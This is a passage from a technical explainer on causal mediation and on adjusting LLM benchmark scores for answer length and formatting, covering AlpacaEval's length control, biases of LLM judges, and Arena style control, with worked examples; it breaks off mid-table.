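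Many authors use "confounder" and "mediator" loosely. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts an LLM judge's verdicts for length, calls length a "confounder" in one passage and one of several "undesirable mediators" in another. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, includes a "confounder analysis" of length, headers and other features. The regression is the same either way, but if length is a mediator, adjusting for it removes part of the effect of switching models.

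### When the mix of prompts is a confounder

In their overview of causal methods, Frauen and colleagues treat the prompt as the confounder, the choice of model as the treatment and the verdict as the outcome. This fits when the prompt influences which model answers, as with the easy and hard prompts in the earlier example. Random pairing removes that influence.

Having both models answer the same prompt also limits confounding, because an easy question is easy for both. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, the question's topic alone can't predict which model wins. Randomly chosen pairs of models produced 72% of the decisive votes in their French data. When they analysed only those votes, the association between bold type and winning barely changed, from 11.0% to 12.4% higher odds per standard deviation. The association with length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, so the way users chose pairs may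 have contributed to the higher figure.

Random pairing does not remove the arrows from the prompt to style and from the prompt to the vote. Suppose a model writes at length mainly on programming requests and is also unusually good at programming. Its long answers will win often, even if length has no effect on voters. The prompt no longer confounds the comparison of models, but it still confounds the relationship between style and votes, which a style adjustment has to estimate.

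### Total, controlled direct and natural direct effects

Imagine that models A and B each face the same opponent. Let Y(a) be 1 if model a's answer wins and 0 if it loses. Let M(a) be the style that model a would use on a given prompt, and let Y(a, m) be the result if somebody set the style of its answer to m. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, define three effects that carry over directly:

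$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(A)] - E[Y(B)]$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect at } m = E[Y(A, m)] - E[Y(B, m)]$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = E[Y(A, M(B))] - E[Y(B, M(B))]$$

The total effect can be used to predict which model users will prefer as shipped. It can be small even when the direct and indirect effects are large, if they work in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* gives the example of a birth control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents some by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. Similarly, a model with weak content and an attractive layout can tie with a model that has better content and a plainer layout.

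The controlled direct effect measures which model users would prefer if both models' answers had the same length, or the same style more generally. "Setting" the style means overriding whatever normally determines it. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, explains this as replacing one line of the process that generates the data, so that the variable takes a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Selecting answers that happened to be long is different, because their length still depends on its usual causes, such as a complicated question.

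The natural direct effect lets style vary as it normally would for one of the models. It shows whether users would still prefer A if A answered each prompt at the length and in the format B would have used.

These effects can all differ. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons with long answers and 50% with short ones, while B wins 50% with either. A writes long answers 80% of the time and B 40%, and length is unrelated to anything else. The total effect is 58% − 50% = 8 points. The controlled direct effect is 10 points if both models write long answers and zero if both write short ones. The natural direct effect with B's lengths is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 points, and the other 4 points of A's lead come from A writing long answers more often. The natural direct effect with A's lengths is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* calls these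 two versions the pure and the total natural direct effect.

A claim about preferences "at equal length" is incomplete unless it specifies which length. A regression with one length coefficient for all models assumes that the choice of length doesn't matter.

Natural effects are attractive because they divide a model's lead into a part due to style and a part due to everything else. But they need stronger assumptions when something caused by the exposure affects both the mediator and the outcome, as substance does here. One assumption that De Stavola and colleagues discuss is that switching the exposure makes the same difference at every value of the mediator. If this were true of style, the natural and controlled direct effects would be equal, so estimating the natural one would add little to a ranking.

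### A case where adjustment succeeds

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 prompts against the same opponent. Half of each model's answers are strong and the rest are weak. A writes long answers 80% of the time and B 40%, whether or not the answer is strong. A weak, short answer wins with probability 0.3. Being strong adds 0.4 to that probability, and being long adds 0.1.

| | Long answers won | Short answers won | All answers won |
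|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Model B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

Of the 2,000 answers, 60% are long. Standardizing both models to that mix gives each a win rate of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%. The controlled direct effect is zero at either length, which is correct because the models have equal substance. A's four-point lead comes entirely from length, because A writes long answers 40 percentage points more often and length adds 10 points to the chance of winning.

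Length was unrelated to strength within each model, so the analyst could fairly compare A's long answers with B's long answers without knowing which answers were strong. A developer could produce data like this by having each model toss a weighted coin before answering and add harmless padding if the coin came up heads.

Users still prefer A as shipped, by 58% to 54%. The adjusted tie measures something different and doesn't show that the unadjusted figures are wrong.

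### Bias, quality or a signal of quality

Whether adjusting for style improves a ranking depends partly on why style affects the votes. People who want to remove its effect can point to judges who reward presentation that doesn't help the reader. *Judging the Judges* found that some LLM judges prefer answers with added filler. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and LLM judges deliberately flawed answers and reported a "concerning bias" in how they rated factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If clear headings lead voters to accept wrong medical advice that they would have rejected in plain text, the ranking becomes less useful, because the headings don't help a patient who follows the advice.

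The opposing view is that presentation is part of how good an answer is, because answers exist to be read. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control, grants that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials improved learning on average and reduced reported mental effort. Those participants were studying rather than voting between chatbots, but many people use chatbots to learn. What counts as style is also debatable. *MedArena* counts citations as a style feature, but a clinician can use a citation to check a claim, so citations are at least partly substance.

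Style could also be correlated with quality without causing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their post on style control that writing out the reasoning on a hard question may make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control* raises the same possibility for positive tone. In the French data, models that used more formatting had higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could happen because formatting itself wins votes or because better models format more.

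The table above shows how hard these are to tell apart. Suppose length has no effect on voters, and strong answers win 70% of the time while weak ones win 30%. Suppose also that 75% of long answers are strong, compared with 50% of short ones. Long answers then win 60% of the time and short ones 50%, so every number in the table stays the same. But now 70% of A's answers are strong, compared with 60% of B's. The same adjustment that correctly found a tie before would now erase A's real advantage.

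A voter who can't check a legal answer may sensibly treat a clear structure as evidence of care. Consistent with this, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in conversations with one user message, but only 7% higher odds in longer ones, where voters had more information. They warn that users decide whether to continue, so the two kinds of conversation may differ in other ways. Structure may also become less useful as evidence over time, since Dubois and colleagues note that a feature that predicts preferences at first can lose its value once developers start optimizing for it.

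Part of this dispute is empirical, since an experiment can establish whether formatting changes votes when the content stays fixed. Whether those changes should count depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason to care about the total effect, because customers will receive the style along with the content. A hospital that puts every answer into its own template will override the style, so the controlled direct effect at that template is closer to what it needs.

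### What a controlled direct effect requires

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists four kinds of confounding that can distort a mediation analysis. Estimating a controlled direct effect requires addressing two of them: common causes of the exposure and the outcome, and common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Random pairing eliminates confounding by common causes of the model and the vote, but not by common causes of style and the vote, the most important of which is substance.

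Comparing answers to the same question doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied LLM judges of medical answers, a doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, within the same question and judge and after adjusting for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. But a model's longer answer may also mention a side effect that a shorter one leaves out.

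*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) examined pairs of Chatbot Arena answers judged by a small Mistral model. After accounting for the answers' lengths and the models that wrote them, it found that the judge's preferences were still associated with a numerical representation of the answers' text. Length and model identity therefore don't capture everything the judge responds to. Such representations can reflect formatting as well as meaning, so the remaining association can't be attributed to substance alone.

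Even with a perfect measure of substance, adjusting for it can remove the difference that the ranking is meant to measure. Suppose 60% of A's answers are strong and 40% of B's are. For both models, 80% of strong answers and 30% of weak ones are long. An answer's chance of winning is, as before, 0.3, plus 0.4 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is long. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 51%. If an analyst adds both strength and length to a regression, the estimated difference between the models falls to zero, because A's only real advantage is that it gives strong answers more often.

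De Stavola and colleagues call a variable in this position an intermediate confounder. The solution is a version of the g-formula that sets style to m but lets each model keep its own substance:

$$P(\text{win} \mid a, \text{style set to } m) = \sum_{x,s} P(\text{win} \mid a, s, m, x)\, P(s \mid a, x)\, P(x)$$

Here x is the prompt and s is substance. With these numbers, A would win 64% of comparisons if all its answers were long, and B would win 56% if all its answers were long. The controlled direct effect is therefore 8 points, and it is the same if all answers are short. The total effect is 9 points, and the remaining point comes from the extra length of strong answers. Leaving substance out of the calculation would give the wrong figure, partly because length is a collider.

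Adjustment also requires overlap, which can fail almost completely for style. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write more plainly. The share of its answers containing bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and their median length fell from about 1,480 characters to 152. Any estimate comparing these two versions "at equal style" would therefore be an extrapolation.

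Overlap can also fail when features vary together. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show that when a system always changes two features together, its data can't be used to estimate the effect of changing only one. The French data sometimes come close to this, because longer answers tend to have more bold type and lists. On the same set of votes, the association with bold type fell from 20.4% higher odds to 11.0% once the regression included length and language features.

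Most versions of the regression also assume that each additional unit of difference in style changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that people may prefer longer answers only up to a point. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar pattern. A difference of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A single coefficient would therefore adjust too little for length among shorter answers and too much among longer ones. A more complicated model isn't always necessary, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* also tested whether the effect of citing varied sources depended on length, and found clear evidence that it did in only one of ten analyses.

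### Different ways to shorten an answer

A controlled direct effect also requires specifying how the style changes. An answer could be cut to 200 words by removing padding or by removing its last three steps. Voters would probably react differently to the two versions, so shortening has no single effect unless the method is specified.

Athey and colleagues distinguish the effect of a feature as a system produces it from the effect of changing that feature alone. Suppose that adding 100 words, with nothing else changed, raises a model's share of votes by one percentage point. When the model writes 100 more words, it also adds 0.5 useful examples on average, and each example raises its share by four points. The total effect of the model's longer answers is then 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 points per 100 words. A developer deciding whether to ask for longer answers wants the three-point figure. A publisher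 trying to remove a bias towards length wants the one-point figure, because using three would penalize models with informative long answers too heavily.

Han's outcome, rather than a vote, was whether the Korean model's advice about securities included required warnings, such as the possibility of losing the money invested. The version trained to write plainly gave these warnings about 22 percentage points less often. When Han added the logarithm of length to a regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han discarded that result because the training had changed the length, so controlling for length was over-adjustment.

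Han then assigned the length by instructing each version of the model to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Truncating finished answers would have removed warnings that came at the end and created the gap under study. With assigned lengths, the gap was 3 to 5 points at the two longer settings and statistically indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. This is good evidence that short answers can account for most of the missing warnings, but it covers only one way of shortening, in which the model decides what to leave out.

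### Ratings that change without any bias

Even if all these conditions hold, a change in Bradley-Terry scores after adjustment doesn't prove that the original scores were biased. Suppose models E and F both write long answers exactly half of the time, and length is unrelated to substance. Length then gives neither model an advantage over the other. Against the same opponent, they have these win rates:

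| | Long answers | Short answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model F | 75% | 25% | 50% |

E's odds of winning are three times F's for long answers (9 against 3) and for short answers (1 against 1/3). For all answers together, however, E's odds are 70/30 ≈ 2.33 and F's are 1, so the ratio is only about 2.33. On the arena scale, E leads by about 147 points in an unadjusted regression and 191 points in one that adjusts for length. The two models have identical styles, so confounding does not explain the difference between the two estimates.

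This property of odds ratios is called non-collapsibility. It arises because odds don't average the way percentages do. E's odds are 9 for long answers and 1 for short ones, which average to 5, but its overall win rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33. The gap in percentage points does average correctly. It is 15 points for long answers and 25 for short ones, which average to 20, the gap between 70% and 50%.

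The example exaggerates the effect of length to make the shift visible. If a long response had only 50% higher odds of winning, a typical 100-point gap in the adjusted regression would be about 99 points in the unadjusted one. Non-collapsibility also can't change the order of models that have the same mix of styles and face the same opponents. It is therefore unlikely to explain why a model moves dozens of places. But it can shift scores slightly, so a small change after adjustment isn't necessarily the result of removing bias.

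An analyst can avoid the problem by converting the regression's results back into win rates, as the g-formula does. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for features of answers. It reports the average change in predicted win probability from a logistic regression that includes the difference in word count. The same calculation for a switch from F to E gives a change of 20 percentage points, whether or not the regression includes length.

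## Adjusting the verdicts of LLM judges for length

The regression method for removing an LLM judge's preference for long answers originated in Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 to fix AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. AlpacaEval did not adjust for length at first because human raters also preferred longer answers, but once it had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier. The length-controlled score became the default in March 2024, according to AlpacaEval's documentation, and papers on training methods still report it.

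### From verdicts to a length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts, chosen to resemble the requests people sent to an early public chatbot. The tested model answers every prompt, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, with the two presented in random order. In the 2024 version, both the judge and the baseline are GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

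Length control starts with a logistic regression that predicts these preferences. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{SD}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so the formula assumes that extra length soon stops mattering. In the instruction term, γ measures how difficult a prompt is for the baseline, and ψ lets the effect of that difficulty vary by model. Dubois and colleagues include this term mainly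 to make the other estimates more precise.

A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each prompt. The software then keeps those difficulties fixed and estimates θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model never changes the scores of old ones. It also means that a model's length coefficient comes only from its own 805 comparisons. The coefficient is positive if, after allowing for the prompts' difficulty, the model did better against the baseline on prompts where it wrote relatively long answers.

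The last step sets the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predictions over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

This is direct standardization in which each prompt is its own stratum and has a weight of 1/805 for every model. A model has only one comparison per prompt, and its answer is rarely exactly as long as the baseline's, so the win rate at equal length can't be calculated from counts in each stratum. The regression predicts it instead, as in the g-formula. The result estimates the win rate the model would have if each of its answers were as long as the baseline's answer to the same prompt, which makes it a controlled direct effect.

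### A worked prediction

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.8 and a length coefficient of 0.6. On a prompt of average difficulty, where the instruction term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(−1) ≈ −0.46, so the total is −1.26 and the predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^1.26) ≈ 22%. Setting the length term to zero changes the total to −0.8 and raises the chance to 31%. If the answer had been one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the same adjustment would have lowered the chance from 42% to 31%.

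Suppose two other prompts have instruction terms of +1 and −1. At equal length, the model's chances are logistic(0.2) ≈ 55% and logistic(−1.8) ≈ 14%, which average about 35%. A prompt halfway between them would give 31%, which differs from that average because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. The software therefore has to predict the result for each prompt and average the predictions, instead of making one prediction for an average prompt.

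### Concise and verbose instructions

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the scores, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with no special instruction, then with instructions to be as concise as possible, and then with instructions to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was verbose. Length control narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. For Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, the raw win rate ranged from 13.7% to 24.6%, and length control reduced the gap to less than one percentage point.

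Other models were less stable. Before the adjustment, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 9.4% when told to be concise and 23.2% when told to be verbose. After the adjustment it scored 21.6% and 33.8%, so the gap fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. The paper's summary measure, the standard deviation across the three instructions relative to the size of the scores, still fell from about 26% to 10%. Part of that drop occurred because length control raised most of these models' scores.

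It's hard to say how small the remaining gaps should be. A concise answer may leave out something useful, in which case it should score lower. A metric that gave all three versions the same score would be difficult to game, but it could miss a real improvement from added detail.

On the leaderboard, length control mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write less. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. Snorkel's Mistral-based model averaged 2,616 characters and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The same pattern could appear if developers had trained the open models to give fuller answers that users wanted.

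### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The main evidence for the adjusted score is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, adjustment raised the Spearman rank correlation (which is 1 when two rankings have the same order) from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models' win rates also ranged from about 2% to 50%, and models so far apart are relatively easy to rank.

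A more basic problem is that Arena voters also reward style. If they like long answers and the length-controlled score removes the effect of length completely, the two rankings should disagree about models whose answers differ greatly in length. The rise to 0.98 is therefore reasonable evidence that length control helps AlpacaEval predict Arena rankings, but only weak evidence that the score measures quality at equal length. One possible explanation for the rise is that GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than Arena voters did, so removing its whole preference brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Arena's than leaving it in.

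Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features. Li and colleagues later adjusted Arena's ranking for length.

Length alone predicted people's choices fairly well in AlpacaEval's human data. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers picked the longer one 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longest answer matched the majority of raters in 62.2% of cases, while an individual rater matched the majority of the others in 65.7%. AlpacaEval's developers suspect that this preference for longer answers reflects how they collected the ratings more than what people want, since their crowd workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

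Another approach is to measure a judge's length preference relative to that of human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A publisher who wants to predict human votes would remove only the excess in GPT-4o-mini's preference. If people prefer longer answers on those prompts, removing all of Qwen2.5-7B's preference would move its verdicts further from human verdicts.

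### The truncation attack

Because each model's length coefficient comes from its own answers, a developer can manipulate it by choosing which answers are short. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. They left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate of this useless model was 3.7%.

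A simple regression shows that the model loses when its answers are short and wins when they match the baseline's length. It attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were long enough. This prediction raised the length-controlled win rate to 25.9%.

Dubois and colleagues reduced the problem with regularization, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and to length only for what remains. The penalty barely changed the scores of ordinary models. It lowered the attack's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw score.

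They also tested two simpler corrections that AlpacaEval users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is a form of stratification. It gives equal weight to the model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

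| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across length instructions | Gain from truncation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Stratification did worst under attack because it gives each stratum half the weight, however few answers it contains. Suppose the attacker leaves 20 answers slightly longer than the baseline's, of which 18 win, and truncates the other 785, of which 12 win. The raw win rate is 30/805 ≈ 3.7%. The length-balanced win rate is the average of 90% and 1.5%, or about 46%, and those 20 answers supply nearly all of it. Here the attacker creates the overlap problem deliberately, but it can also arise without an attack. If a model almost always writes more than the baseline, its few shorter answers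 will determine half its score.

Length normalization resisted the attack best because it rescales one overall figure and never gives extra weight to the surviving answers. However, the result does not behave like a win rate. With length control, a model's score against the baseline and the baseline's score against the model add up to 100%, and the baseline scores 50% against itself. Most methods that divide by length lack these properties.

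None of these corrections protects against attacks that don't involve length. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by returning the same specially crafted text to every prompt.

### How papers use length control in 2026

Papers on training methods often report the raw and length-controlled win rates side by side. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the length-controlled rate as an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it "debiased", which leaves out the assumptions behind that estimate.

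Other papers have applied the method beyond chatbots. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations and finds that the adjusted and raw win rates agree within one or two points. This is unsurprising because a translation's length depends largely on the original text. The paper recommends about 400 items per comparison and uses raw win rates instead when it splits the results by translation direction.

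*NoeVera* (2026) has two LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. It fits a regression that predicts the score from the logarithm of the answer's length, then uses it to estimate each system's score at 1,240 words. AlpacaEval would instead use the length of the baseline's answer to each prompt. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and did not change the ranking. Judges may reward length less when they follow a detailed rubric, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

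A researcher can also tell the judge to disregard length. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) does this with AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and reports a raw win rate that counts each tie as half a win. But an instruction may not be enough. AlpacaEval's developers edited the prompt of their original GPT-4 judge to reduce its preference for length, and the judge still picked the longer answer 68% of the time.

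### Different judges and baselines

All these variations can appear under the name AlpacaEval, but their scores are not comparable. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and ran every comparison against two baselines. Their best version of Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 45.32% against GPT-4o and 70.18% against the June 2023 GPT-4. They point out that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to the original judge and baseline and has not been established for their set-up.

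Changing the baseline also changes the length at which models are compared. Matching the baseline's length means writing about 2,000 characters when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, but little more than half that when it is the June 2023 GPT-4. A model that is good at short answers but rambles in long ones could deserve different scores at the two lengths. The regression can predict a model's score against any other model on the leaderboard, but only if strengths and length preferences combine as its formula assumes.

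Some baselines also produce better rankings than others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, without adjusting for length. Depending on the judge, the rank correlation with human votes was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best. Very strong and very weak baselines did badly because they win or lose nearly every comparison, which gives little information about how the other models differ. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the other models on about 500 of 750 prompts. The same pattern appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts.

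Changing the judge can move scores by a similar amount. In a small check by Dubois and colleagues, the June 2023 GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. All three judges in that check ranked the five models in the same order, but later models have scores that are closer together.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that the effect of length control on a close comparison can depend on the judge and the method. Three judges gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Ayyagari then adjusted for length in two ways, by keeping only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and by fitting a logistic regression evaluated at zero length difference. After adjustment, the order of the two models varied with the judge and the method. By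 contrast, Qwen3-Next-80B, which wrote longer answers than the larger Qwen3-235B, stayed ahead of it with every judge and both adjustments.

The two adjustments can give different results because they cover different prompts. Matching on length uses only answers of similar length, which may come from unusual prompts. The regression covers all the prompts but relies on its formula wherever the lengths were far apart.

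This reliance is riskiest for models that write very long answers. Tsai and colleagues trained one version of Llama whose answers averaged 5,324 characters. Against the June 2023 GPT-4, its raw win rate was 64.21% and its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 69.46%. Correcting for a general preference for long answers should have lowered the win rate. It may have risen because this model's longest answers did worse than its other answers, perhaps because some of them rambled or hit the length limit. Removing the teacher model's sample answers from its training lowered the length-controlled score by 14.1 points but raised the raw score by 1.9. The apparent benefit of those samples therefore depends on the adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues had not validated for such long answers.

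### Standard errors that are too small

AlpacaEval's software prints a standard error beside each score. For the raw win rate, the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of 805 prompts. With simple win-or-lose verdicts and a score near 50%, it is 50/√805 ≈ 1.76 points. For the length-controlled win rate, Tsai and colleagues found that the printed standard errors were at most 0.26 points. They don't use these values to compare models because, they explain, the values measure error in the regression fit and leave out variation from sampling prompts.

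Their trained 8B Llama model scored 45.32% against GPT-4o, and the much larger 70B model scored 41.40%. If each score had a standard error of 0.26 points, this gap of 3.92 points would be more than ten times the standard error of the difference. If the standard errors were instead like those of the raw scores, 1.76 and 1.72 points, the gap would be only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence that the 8B model is better.

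A bootstrap gives a more realistic estimate. The analyst draws 805 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refits the regression and recalculates the score. The spread of the scores over 1,000 draws shows how much the score depends on the prompts. Since both models answered the same prompts, each draw should use the same selection for both, and the analyst should record the difference between their scores.

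Even this leaves out the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on the same AlpacaEval answers, with settings meant to make its verdicts repeatable. Any two runs disagreed on 5.29% of comparisons on average. Most of this noise averaged out, and every run had the same models in its top one, top three and top five. The limited number of prompts was a bigger problem, leaving four of the nine neighbouring pairs statistically indistinguishable in a ranking of ten models by raw win rate.

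### Estimating several biases together

LLM judges have biases besides a preference for length, and adjusting for one at a time can confuse their effects. If a judge favours models from its own company and those models write long answers, a regression without a term for the company may attribute some of the favouritism to length. AlpacaEval fits each model separately, so any such favouritism instead goes into the model term and stays in the final score.

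Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate several biases at once on MT-Bench. For pairwise comparisons, their version of the Bradley-Terry model has this form:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + u_j + \beta\,\Delta L + \lambda_A - \lambda_B)$$

Here θ is a model's ability, γ is the average advantage of appearing first, and u_j is how far judge j departs from that average. ΔL is the standardized difference in length, and λ is the judge's bias towards models from its own family. Katoch and colleagues fit this model jointly with a second one for MT-Bench's scores from 1 to 10. The second model accounts for how strict each judge is and how hard each question is.

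The length coefficient was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.058 to 0.268. Between two otherwise equal answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The coefficient for favouring the judge's own model family was larger, at 0.411, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, but the paper gives no interval for it. The position coefficient was −0.165, so the judge favoured the second answer. Its printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, although the paper treats the effect as established. The upper end may be a misprint for −0.076, which would make the interval symmetrical around the estimate.

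Correcting for all these effects changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. The paper reports that models affiliated with the provider received the largest upward corrections, which is puzzling because removing a judge's favouritism towards its own family should lower those models' scores. Position may be responsible, since some models appeared second much more often than first, but the published results show only the combined effect of the corrections.

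Katoch and colleagues interpret the length coefficient as a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Their statistical model can't show that, because it has one ability score for each AI model and no measure of what any particular answer contains. AlpacaEval's length coefficient has the same limitation. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for known biases doesn't guarantee that the corrected score measures the right thing.

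Their estimate also applies only to the judges in their data. *Reliability without Validity* suggests that judges' sensitivity to length has shrunk considerably over the past two generations of models. A benchmark that changes its judge therefore needs a new estimate of the length coefficient, and one that combines several judges may need a separate coefficient for each.

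## Adjusting arena rankings for length and formatting

Arenas adjust for style inside the Bradley-Terry regression that produces their scores. All models share one coefficient for each style feature, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. A single developer has little influence over a shared coefficient, because every other model's battles also affect it.

### The style-control regression

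LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 with four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For a battle between models A and B, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

As before, β is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. If the answers have $f_A$ and $f_B$ tokens, the length difference is

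$$z = \text{standardize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length, and explains why with two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, and their ratio is −20/1,020 ≈ −0.02. An answer of 20 tokens is half as long as one of 40, and their ratio is −20/60 ≈ −0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two pairs alike. LMSYS then standardizes the ratios to have a standard deviation of one over all battles, which makes the coefficients for length and headers roughly comparable.

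The ratio works less well for features that many answers lack. An answer with one header and an answer with fifteen both have a ratio of 1 when compared with an answer that has none. If neither answer has a header, the formula divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to set the result to zero by hand.

The adjusted score is β, which predicts votes between answers that match on all four features. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25 and a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents'. The regression attributes 0.25 log-odds of the model's apparent strength to length, so its adjusted score is about 43 points lower than its ordinary one.

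### The first results

In the 2024 data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an advantage of one standard deviation in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for markdown, the notation that chatbots use for formatting, were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold phrases. These correspond to 2% or 3% higher odds.

Markdown looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression. The coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.056 for bold phrases and 0.044 for headers. Longer answers tend to have more of all three, so these coefficients included part of the association between length and preference. Leaving out markdown instead changed the length coefficient less, raising it only to 0.267.

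The choice of features also affected the ranking. Several models tied for sixth place before adjustment.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
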